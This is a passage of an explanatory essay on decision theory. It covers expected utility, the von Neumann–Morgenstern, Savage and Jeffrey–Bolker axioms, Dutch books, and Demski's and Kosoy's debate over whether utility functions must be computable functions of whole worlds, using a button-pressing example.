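# Objections to utility functions from within Bayesian decision theory, and the alternatives of radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism

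## What does it mean to represent values by a utility function?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and values. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act. The standard version is expected utility theory. An agent who follows it assigns each possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome would be. It picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), Leonard Savage (1954) and Richard Jeffrey (1965) gave it its main modern forms. The Bayesian version treats the probabilities as the agent's own degrees of belief and adds a rule for revising them as evidence comes in.

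Most critics of Bayesian decision theory argue that sensible people break its rules. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, keeps nearly all of Bayesian theory and calls his view conservative. But in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he rejects the idea that an agent's values are a function on complete possible universes. Radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism also depart from the standard theory, but they change its account of belief. All three approaches rely on the same few tools.

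### Worlds, events and averages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10.

A world is a complete description of how things are. Here only the weather and the umbrella can vary, so there are four worlds. To give each world a probability, we need one more number, the chance that the walker takes the umbrella. Suppose it is one half whatever the weather.

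| World | Weather | Umbrella | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | rain | taken | 0.3 | 5 |
| w2 | no rain | taken | 0.2 | 5 |
| w3 | rain | left | 0.3 | 0 |
| w4 | no rain | left | 0.2 | 10 |

An event, which philosophers also call a proposition, is anything that can be true or false and can have a probability. In the usual treatment an event is a set of worlds, so "it rains" is the set containing w1 and w3, and its probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Probabilities obey three axioms: none is negative, an event that must happen has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

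A random variable assigns a real number to every world. The last column of the table is a random variable, and it is also the walker's utility function, which means that its expected value can be used to rank options. The expected value, or expectation, is the average weighted by probability. Over the whole table, it is 1.5 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4.5.

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls within A:

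P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Given rain, for instance, world w3 has probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A conditional expectation is the average of a random variable over an event, weighted by these conditional probabilities. Expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 given that the walker takes the umbrella, and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 given that the walker leaves it. Under the theory, taking it is therefore the better choice.

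The same calculation works for events nobody chooses. Given rain, expected utility is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and given no rain it is 7.5. Weighting these by the probabilities of rain and no rain, 0.6 and 0.4, gives the overall 4.5 again. Unlike the expected utilities of the two acts, these two figures depend on the guess that the walker takes the umbrella half the time. Jeffrey's theory needs probabilities for the acts an agent is still deciding between, but some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, think the agent should have none.

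### From preferences to numbers

The walker's ranking of the three outcomes isn't enough to determine the numbers 5, 0 and 10. The numbers 4, 2 and 8 give the same ranking, but they make taking the umbrella worth 4 and leaving it worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. The advice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers, and something other than the ranking has to determine those sizes.

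Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used gambles to measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can place Bangkok on a scale between the other two by raising the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales represent the same preferences, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. In general, if u represents the preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b.

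This procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four axioms about preferences themselves. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. The traveller has a verdict on Bangkok against Cardiff, and on every lottery over the three cities.
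- Transitivity: if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if one option lies between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. For Bangkok, that is the lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff.
- Independence: replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize at least as good never makes the lottery worse. If the traveller likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff is at least as good as one between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

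Suppose an agent has preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Completeness is open to doubt because it isn't obvious that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. The usual reply is that the same people accept a small chance of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

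Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to independence in 1953. Suppose one ticket is drawn from a hundred, numbered 1 to 100. People choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain money. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing for both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, reasoning that they will probably go home with nothing anyway.

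No utility function fits both choices. The first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. The only change between the choices was to a prize that both options share, and under the independence axiom a shared prize should make no difference. Decision theorists disagree about whether people should change their choices or theorists should drop the axiom.

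Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, but a mountaineer wondering about the weather on the summit isn't given any. Savage's theorem covers her case by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The options in his theorem are acts. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world, where the states are the things outside the agent's control. If the mountaineer would rather win a prize in the event of a storm than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, then by Savage's definition she thinks a storm is more likely than heads.

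Savage's axioms include completeness, transitivity and a relative of independence that he called the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two acts ignores the states in which they have the same outcome. Other axioms ensure that the agent's beliefs can be inferred from its bets. For example, the value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. Savage proved that preferences satisfying all the axioms determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

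Savage gets this much from preferences alone by assuming a very large set of options. The agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes pointed out that these include an act that brings total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, doesn't require preferences over such impossible acts, but it doesn't determine a unique probability function.

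### Being representable and having a utility function

Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes preference as the fundamental concept in the orthodox approach. An observer derives the utilities from the agent's preferences, much as the traveller's 0.75 for Bangkok came from indifference between a trip and a lottery. The proofs would also hold for an agent with no such quantity inside it.

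Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham with Jonathan Weisberg have all argued that an agent that fits the expected-utility description also fits others. In some of these, its degrees of belief break the probability axioms and it maximises something other than expected utility. Concluding that the agent really has the probabilities and utilities in the expected-utility description therefore requires a further premise. One could stipulate that having a utility function just means having the corresponding preferences, but one would then have to explain why the expected-utility description is more useful than its rivals.

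The distinction matters for Demski's argument. One reason he considers for thinking that a utility function must be computable is that it can be pictured as an actual module in the brain, which has to take in a world and output a number. The representation theorems alone don't support that picture.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Nor do the theorems establish that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. The best-known arguments for that turn on guaranteed losses.

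A money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle. Suppose the traveller finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, but strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. The traveller starts with a ticket to Amsterdam and is willing to swap it for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay, say, $10 to swap back to Amsterdam. The traveller now has the original ticket and $10 less, and a dealer can repeat the trades.

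A similar device for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. William Talbott's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008), a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives about the simplest case, in which an agent believes a statement and its denial each to degree 0.51. If the statement is that it will rain, the agent will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1.

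The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that anyone whose betting odds violate the probability axioms is open to some Dutch book. Two proofs from 1955 show the converse, that odds that obey the axioms are never open to a Dutch book, given suitable limits on the bets allowed.

It is unclear how much the Dutch book argument proves. The agent can decline to bet. Alan Hájek has also stressed that a bookie who could guarantee the agent a loss could guarantee the agent a gain by reversing every bet, although he showed how to repair the argument by letting agents also accept bets that are better than fair. The argument is stronger if the loss is treated only as a symptom of an underlying fault. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, took that fault to be a kind of inconsistency.

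Logical truths pose a harder problem. The stricter versions of the axioms give every logical truth probability 1, so an agent who assigns 0.5 to a complicated sentence that is logically true faces a sure loss. Yet if the agent has no idea whether the sentence is true, 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty.

### The rule for learning

The axioms constrain beliefs at a single moment. Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule for updating beliefs over time. When an agent learns E for certain, its new probability for A is its old probability for A given E. If the walker looks out and sees rain, the probabilities of w2 and w4 drop to 0, and those of w1 and w3 rise from 0.3 to 0.5 each. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0, and taking it has an expected utility of 5.

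The words "for certain" limit when the rule applies. In the philosopher Gallow's formulation, it applies when experience justifies absolute certainty in the evidence, "nothing stronger, and nothing else". It does not apply when a glance through a dirty window makes you somewhat more confident that it is raining.

There is a Dutch book argument for conditionalization too, due to David Lewis and Paul Teller, and Talbott works through an example. An agent gives S and T a probability of 1/5 each and gives 1/10 to both being true, so the probability of S given T is 1/2. The agent is about to find out whether T is true and nothing more. If it is, the agent will move to 0.6 on S, where conditionalization would give 0.5. A bookie who knows this makes two deals in advance:

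1. He sells the agent, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if T is true.
2. He buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, on the understanding that the deal is off if T is false.

If T is false, the agent loses 2 cents. If T is true, the agent gains 8 cents on the first ticket, but then pays the bookie 60 cents to buy back the bet on S that it sold him for 50. The two bets on S cancel whether or not S is true, so the agent loses 10 cents on them and again loses 2 cents overall.

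The Dutch book works only if the bookie knows in advance how the agent plans to depart from conditionalization, and if the evidence is a plain statement that T is true or false, which the agent then believes with certainty. Gallow argues that Dutch book arguments for conditionalization are invalid in any case.

### Which assumption each alternative gives up

One can therefore reject some parts of the standard theory and keep others. The Encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Of the three alternatives discussed here, only infra-Bayesianism, which works with imprecise probabilities, clearly fits one of these categories. The other two stay closer to the standard theory and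 alter what values attach to or how beliefs may change.

| Framework | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Event-based utility (Jeffrey and Bolker) | values on whole worlds | one probability distribution, and values that average correctly |
| Radical probabilism (Jeffrey) | evidence that is certain, and mandatory conditionalization | probabilities that cohere at any one time |
| Infra-Bayesianism | the single probability distribution | the utility function |

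An agent can give up more than one of these at once. For example, Demski starts by assigning values to events, as Jeffrey and Bolker do, then lets the agent revise its expectations in any way that does not make it too easy to Dutch-book.

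## Must a utility function be a computable function of whole worlds?

Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. He doesn't recall anyone stating and defending it in writing, and he admits he may be attacking a straw man, but he expects that many people assume much of it. The view combines a claim about worlds, a claim about what utility depends on, and a claim about computation.

### Reductive utility

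The claim about worlds is that each world in an agent's sample space is roughly a possible physical configuration of the universe. On this view, the universe is made of some basic stuff, such as particles or fields, and is completely described by a list of elementary facts about that stuff, none of which follows logically from the others. The motive is the usual one for physical reductionism, that if tables, brains and economies consist of particles, a complete account of the particles leaves nothing out. Demski allows small departures from this view, such as including facts about where in the universe the agent is.

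On this view, utility is a function of those worlds, so it can represent preferences about things the agent will never observe, such as a parent's wish for her children to be happy after her death. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards that depend only on what it observes.

However, the utility function must leave no uncertainty about value once the physical facts are known, so any moral facts have to follow from the physical ones. If an agent values beauty but its worlds are lists of particle positions, the function has to pick out the beautiful things from those positions.

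Most of Demski's argument depends on the claim about computation. We can represent a world as an infinite string of bits, each giving the truth or falsity of one elementary fact. A utility function U is computable if some program, given any world and any permitted error ε, prints a number within ε of the world's utility and halts. The program reads as many bits of the world as it needs.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives some reasons for wanting utility functions to be computable, though Demski hopes his readers won't find them convincing. An agent has to use its utility function, and it seems unable to use one it can't evaluate. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences.

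The philosopher James Joyce gives a standard reply, which Lopez-Wild quotes in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure." Joyce thinks it is enough if a third party who knows the agent's preferences could describe the agent as maximising expected utility.

Lopez-Wild has a better argument for computability, which avoids Joyce's reply because it starts from preferences. People, animals and learning algorithms are most likely all computable systems, so Lopez-Wild assumes that for any simple gamble, some program can list everything the agent likes better and everything it likes less. Lopez-Wild then proves that if the agent's preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a computable utility function represents them.

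The theorem assumes an agent with preferences over all gambles on whole outcomes. Its definition of a computable ranking also requires continuity, which means roughly that a small enough change to a gamble never overturns a strict preference. Someone who thinks rational preferences can be discontinuous will reject the theorem because of this requirement.

Demski later admitted that he had put the computability requirement into reductive utility because he wanted to make three separate points:

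- An agent's beliefs can attach directly to events, without any worlds underneath.
- An agent's utilities can attach directly to events too.
- An uncomputable utility function looks strange if utility is basically a function of worlds. It looks more natural if the agent's values are expectations about events, and the function of worlds is only something that would justify those expectations.

He called the choice between the two packages a false dichotomy, set up for illustration. One can therefore keep worlds and a utility function on them while denying that the function must be computable. The examples that follow concern only whether it must be computable.

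### Why a computable function is continuous

Take any world ω and run the program on it with permitted error ε. The program halts, so it has read only finitely many bits of ω, say the first n. Now take any other world ω′ with the same first n bits. The program runs in exactly the same way on ω′ and prints the same number, q. Both utilities lie within ε of q, so:

|U(ω) − U(ω′)| ≤ |U(ω) − q| + |q − U(ω′)| ≤ 2ε

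If we run the program with ε/2 instead, the two utilities differ by at most ε. So U is continuous, meaning that for any margin, however small, some finite opening stretch of a world settles its utility to within that margin.

So far, n may depend on the world. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses a stronger result from computable analysis. For each ε, a single horizon H works for every world, and a program can find it.

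To see why, suppose no single horizon worked. Then the program would read every bit of infinitely many finite strings without halting. Infinitely many of these strings would start with the same bit, infinitely many of those would share the same second bit, and so on. Choosing these bits in turn gives an infinite string on which the program never halts, which contradicts the assumption that it halts on every world. To find H, we can run the program on all strings of length 1, then all strings of length 2, and so on, until it halts on every string of a given length without needing more bits.

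The usual objective in reinforcement learning has this property. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts it by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. The rewards from step H onwards can change the total by at most 0.9^H / (1 − 0.9), which is less than 0.1 when H is 44.

### The button

Demski's counterexample comes from the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Each day it is happy to wait one more, but if it waits for ever it gets −10.

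We can write a world as a string with one bit per day, where 1 marks a press. A program that looks for a 1 can print 10 as soon as it finds a 1, but on the string 000000… it searches forever.

No other program can compute the button preference either. Suppose one could, and we ran it on the all-zero world with a permitted error of 1. It would have to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading some finite number of bits, n. On the world with n zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same n zeros and print the same number, but the utility of that world is 10. The program fails because the button preference is discontinuous at the all-zero world, where utility drops by 20.

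A weaker standard would allow this preference. Suppose the program may revise its answer any number of times before settling on one. It can start with −10 and switch to 10 if it finds a button press. It settles on the right answer in every world, but if the agent never presses the button, an observer can never know that the answer is final.

Whether a program can compute the utility also depends on how the string describes the world. We could add a bit at the front that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does, and a program could then read the utility from that bit. But a 1 followed by zeros forever would then describe no world, because the first bit means that the agent presses the button and no later bit records a press.

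Every way of describing worlds that lets a program recover both the utility and each day's record has this defect. To show this, we start with descriptions of worlds where the first press comes on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. We then build a new string one bit at a time, always choosing a bit that infinitely many of the remaining descriptions share. Any program that halts on this string reads only a finite part of it, and descriptions of worlds with arbitrarily late presses begin with the same part. The program therefore returns a utility of 10 and, for any given day, no press, so no world fits the string.

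We could avoid the problem by recognising only two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed", but that description is too coarse to represent what the agent observes, one day at a time.

Computability also rules out the payoffs of the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n if the first head comes on toss n. The expected payoff is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, which is infinite. A computable utility function can't grow without limit, because for a given ε there are only 2^H opening strings of length H. The program therefore prints only finitely many numbers, and every utility lies within ε of one of them.

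Many theorists would be glad to exclude unbounded utilities anyway. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) studied an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include all computable functions. He proved, under some further assumptions, one of which he grants may be implausible, that if the agent's utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This result doesn't count against the button preference, because its values all lie between −10 and 10.

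### Updating an expectation without computing a utility

An agent with the button preference may still be able to compute everything it needs. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and probability 2^−(t+1) to first pressing it on day t. The probabilities are then 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on, which add up to the other 1/2.

After n days without a press, the possible first presses from day n + 1 onwards have a total prior probability of 2^−(n+1). The probability of never pressing is still 1/2 before rescaling. By conditionalization, the chance that the agent ever presses the button is now:

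2^−(n+1) / (2^−(n+1) + 1/2) = 1 / (2^n + 1)

If that chance is p, expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which comes to 20/(2^n + 1) − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 5 | 1/33 | −9.39 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

The agent's initial expected utility equals the probability-weighted average of its possible expected utilities after day 1. At the start, the agent gives probability 1/4 to pressing on day 1, which would raise its expected utility to 10, and 3/4 to not pressing, which would lower it to −3.33. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, the value in the top row.

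The agent keeps a probability for the event "I press the button at some point" and revises it each day, so it never inspects an infinite string. Demski adds that such an agent would press immediately, since pressing is worth 10 and every row of the table is worth less. He doesn't claim to have solved the procrastination paradox, which is difficult because an agent may be unable to work out what it will do. The agents he prefers, which revise their expectations by a method called logical induction, would press the button in this simple case if they had any uncertainty at all. But they could put off pressing for ever if waiting brought some real benefit.

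The table answers the argument that an agent can't use a utility function it can't evaluate, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop believing in worlds. The calculation began with a distribution over day-by-day histories and a utility for each, and Demski himself notes that an agent could evaluate events this way within the ordinary theory.

### Kosoy's halting program

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, reviewed Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and found the event-based framework interesting but the case for it weak. She complained that Demski never defines the framework precisely. She agreed that agents need a way to cope when their picture of physics changes, but thought infra-Bayesian methods could provide one without abandoning utility functions. Her longest objection concerned computability. She argued that Demski's agent can update its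 expectation because he chose a convenient distribution, and asked how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the relevant conditional expectations are computable.

Her counterexample keeps the button preference but changes what determines the presses. At the beginning of time, coin flips select a computer program. If the program halts after exactly n steps, the button goes down on day n. If the program runs forever, it never does.

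To simulate the first hundred days of this process, we run the computer for a hundred steps, flip a coin whenever it reads a new bit of its program, and record whether and when it halts. If it reads at most one bit per step, it reads at most a hundred bits, so we can also go through every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability of each hundred-day record. The same method works for any number of days, so the distribution over histories is computable.

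But no program can compute the chance that the button ever goes down. The coin flips select a particular program of length L with probability 2^−L, so this chance is the sum of 2^−L over all the programs that halt, which is called Chaitin's constant, Ω. (The programming language must not let any program be the opening part of another, so that the computer can tell when it has read a whole program.)

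The reason is that anyone who could compute Ω could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve. Suppose we want to know which programs of length L or less will halt:

1. Compute a fraction r that is below Ω by less than 2^−L.
2. Run all programs side by side. Whenever one halts, add its probability to a running total. The total approaches Ω, so at some point it passes r.
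3. Stop there. Any program of length L or less that is still running will never halt. If it did, it would add at least 2^−L to the total and push it above Ω, which is impossible.

For an agent facing Kosoy's button, expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, which is uncomputable. It remains uncomputable however long the agent waits without seeing a press. The agent can compute Ω_n, the probability that the program halts within n steps. After n days without a press, the chance of an eventual press is (Ω − Ω_n) / (1 − Ω_n). If the agent could compute this chance on even one day, it could solve for Ω.

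In Demski's example, the agent knows that the probability remaining for late presses after n days is exactly 2^−(n+1). In Kosoy's example, the agent can watch Ω_n rise towards Ω but cannot compute the remaining gap.

Joyce's reply doesn't help much here. Suppose the agent can choose between Kosoy's gamble and a sure utility of c, for any fraction c between −10 and 10. If it always chose correctly, its choices would reveal whether 20Ω − 10 is above or below c, and an observer could approximate Ω as closely as they liked by varying c. So the agent's choices would be uncomputable too, however it arrived at them.

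The three probability axioms stated earlier deal with finitely many events at a time, so they require the chance of an eventual press to be at least Ω_n for every n, but they don't require it to equal the limit of those numbers. An agent could therefore avoid the problem by setting the chance at 1. It would agree with the true distribution about every finite stretch of days, and its expected utility would be 10, which is easy to compute. But after a million days without a press, it would still be exactly as confident that one was coming as it was on the first day. To exclude this, most mathematicians add an axiom of countable additivity, under which the probability of an eventual press must equal the sum of the probabilities of a first press on each day, which is Ω.

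### What computable utilities guarantee

If utility is computable, expected utility is computable under every computable distribution over day-by-day records. The agent finds the horizon H for its chosen ε, lists the 2^H opening strings, computes a utility for each to within ε, and averages the results, weighted by probability. If it has already observed some days, it leaves out the strings that don't match and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Kosoy's example shows that the button preference lacks this property, since whether the agent can do this kind of calculation depends on the distribution.

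Computable utilities lose this advantage when the evidence is infinitely precise. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives an example based on an increasing sequence of fractions that a program can list but whose limit, α, no program can compute. The fractions are used to define a computable distribution over the points of a square. Given that a point is exactly on the left edge, its height is uniformly distributed between α and 1. If utility is the point's height, the utility function is computable, but an agent that learns the point is exactly on the left edge has an expected utility of (1 + α)/2, which is uncomputable.

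Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, proved a more general result of this kind. They constructed two computable random quantities for which the distribution of one, given the other, encodes the halting problem. So no algorithm, however slow, can do Bayesian inference in general. But they also showed that conditional distributions become computable when measurements contain sufficiently smooth independent random noise. In any case, after finitely many days an agent has seen only finitely many bits, so the guarantee holds for that agent and Kosoy's objection to the button preference still applies.

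### Does anyone need uncomputable values?

Kosoy also doubted that agents need uncomputable utility functions. She distrusted "generalization for the sake of generalization" and preferred to understand the simplest interesting case first. Theorists are still far from thoroughly understanding rational agents with computable utilities.

Results about learning partly support her. Yang and his co-authors asked when an agent in an unknown environment can learn to pursue an objective. They call an objective PAC-learnable, for "probably approximately correct", if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of steps. The limit may depend on the permitted error, the required confidence and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved that every computable objective is PAC-learnable. In their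 proof, the learner replaces the objective with one that depends only on the steps up to the horizon H, and then applies an existing algorithm for fixed-length problems. Computability isn't strictly necessary, since they also give a learnable objective that doesn't meet their conditions.

Goals of the form "eventually reach the target" can be intractable for reinforcement learning. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes an agent with two actions. Each time the agent tries the first, it reaches the target with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The second leads to a dead end with the same probability. The agent doesn't know which action is which. It is certain to reach the target eventually if it keeps repeating the first action, but it never will by repeating the second.

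Until the agent sees something happen, it can only guess. After N tries, the chance that it has seen anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion, a million tries give it a chance of about one in a thousand. For any number of tries, p could be so small that the agent almost certainly sees nothing, so no algorithm can guarantee a good policy. This is less of a problem for an agent that discounts the future. When p is tiny, both actions will probably change nothing for a very long time, so a wrong guess loses almost no discounted utility.

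Yang and colleagues proved the general result for objectives written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". Such an objective is learnable in their sense only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether the agent has met it. An agent with the button preference needn't face this problem, since it may already know which action presses the button. But if the agent has to discover how to satisfy the preference, the preference is in general unlearnable.

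This doesn't make the preference irrational. The theorem is about a guarantee that must hold however small p is. A Bayesian agent with a prior over p can still compare the two actions by their expected utility, even without a guarantee that it will choose well.

Kosoy also objects that there may be no optimal policy if the utility function is discontinuous. Suppose we change the button preference so that pressing on day t has utility 10 − 1/t, while never pressing still has utility −10. Pressing a day later is then always better, so no policy is optimal. Demski responds by asking for less than an optimum. An agent that presses on day 100 loses at most 0.01 compared with any alternative, and a theory of rationality could require only a bound on such losses.

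He admits such preferences because he wants to capture every preference a coherent agent could have, so as not to rule out some that people actually hold. People do state goals in this form. Researchers turned to temporal logic partly because it is hard to write a reward function that produces the behaviour they want, but easy to write "the car eventually reaches the goal" or "the pole always stays up".

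A computable substitute changes what the agent wants. Suppose a press on day t is worth 20 × 0.999^t − 10, and never pressing is still worth −10. This function is continuous and computable. But a press on day 693 is worth about 0, halfway between the best and worst outcomes, whereas the original agent didn't mind the delay. A discount factor closer to 1 only moves the halfway point to a later day.

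Demski is right that a computable agent can have an uncomputable utility function and act sensibly on it, at least when its beliefs are simple enough. But as Kosoy says, he hasn't shown that this is possible in general, and her halting program shows that it can fail even when the agent's beliefs about each finite stretch of days are easy to compute. Neither of them has settled whether people value "eventually" without any discount or would accept a very patient computable substitute. If the substitute is good enough, the case for attaching values to events has to rest on advantages unrelated to computability.

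## Can values attach to events instead of worlds?

Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory in which values attach to events instead of worlds, and published it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he credits the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the logician Kurt Gödel with helping him bring the book about. Bolker published the theorem behind the theory in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to decisions in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

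Jeffrey's agent prefers event A to event B if it would rather learn that A is true than that B is true. Jeffrey calls the value of an event its desirability.

The events form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B are in it, so are "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". The algebra has one certain event, T, which can be written as "it rains or it doesn't", and one impossible event, which the agent doesn't rank. A world would be an event so specific that no other event in the algebra could add detail to it. The algebra need not contain any worlds, and Bolker's theorem assumes that it contains none.

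In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, actions are events too, so "I take the umbrella" has a probability and a desirability, just as "it rains" does. Savage's theory keeps acts, states and outcomes separate. Besides avoiding impossible acts, Jeffrey–Bolker lets the agent have beliefs about its own choices, which *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing the two theories, counts as a further advantage.

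### The axioms

A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as desirable as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means it is indifferent. Bolker's axioms are as follows.

- Order: for any two possible events, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If they are incompatible and A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.
- Impartiality: suppose no two of A, B and C can be true together, A ~ B, and C is better or worse than both. If (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every possible D incompatible with A and B.
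- Continuity: suppose each of the events A₁, A₂, … implies the next, and A is the event that at least one of them is true. If B ≻ A ≻ C, then B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C for every large enough n. The same holds if each event follows from the next and A is the event that all of them are true, as long as A is possible.
- Atomlessness: every possible event A has a more specific possible event B, which implies A although A doesn't imply B.

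The algebra must also be complete, meaning that it contains the "or" of any collection of its events, even an infinite one. This is unrelated to whether preferences are complete.

*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) illustrates the less obvious axioms with an example. Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which will accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. The editor handling it is either Alice or Bob. Under the averaging axiom, news that the paper was either accepted or rejected is worse than news that it was accepted and better than news that it was rejected.

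Impartiality provides a test of whether two events are equally probable. Suppose each of the three decisions has probability 1/3, and acceptance is worth 1, revision 0.5 and rejection 0. Eve doesn't care who accepts the paper, but acceptance under Alice has probability 1/9 and acceptance under Bob 2/9.

The news "accepted under Alice or rejected" is then worth (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/3) = 0.25, and "accepted under Bob or rejected" is worth (2/9) / (2/9 + 1/3) = 0.4. Eve prefers the second because its good part is more probable. If we replace rejection with revision, the two values become 0.625 and 0.7, so "accepted under Bob" again comes out as more probable. If two equally good events pass the test with some third event, the axiom requires them to pass it with every other third event.

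Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, finds this axiom unsatisfactory in one respect. Its test makes sense only if we already expect the value of an "or" to be a probability-weighted average, which the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same defect.

Continuity here applies to events, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, so the button preference can satisfy it even though utility is discontinuous at the world where the agent never presses the button.

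Broome also points out that averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Independence covers mixtures with any probabilities, even gambles in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, events keep their own probabilities when the agent joins them with "or".

Attaching values to events still doesn't allow the Allais choices. If an agent ranks Allais's gambles as events, and the value of a sum of money doesn't depend on which gamble it came from, averaging leads to the same two contradictory inequalities as before.

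### Why utility and expected utility are the same thing

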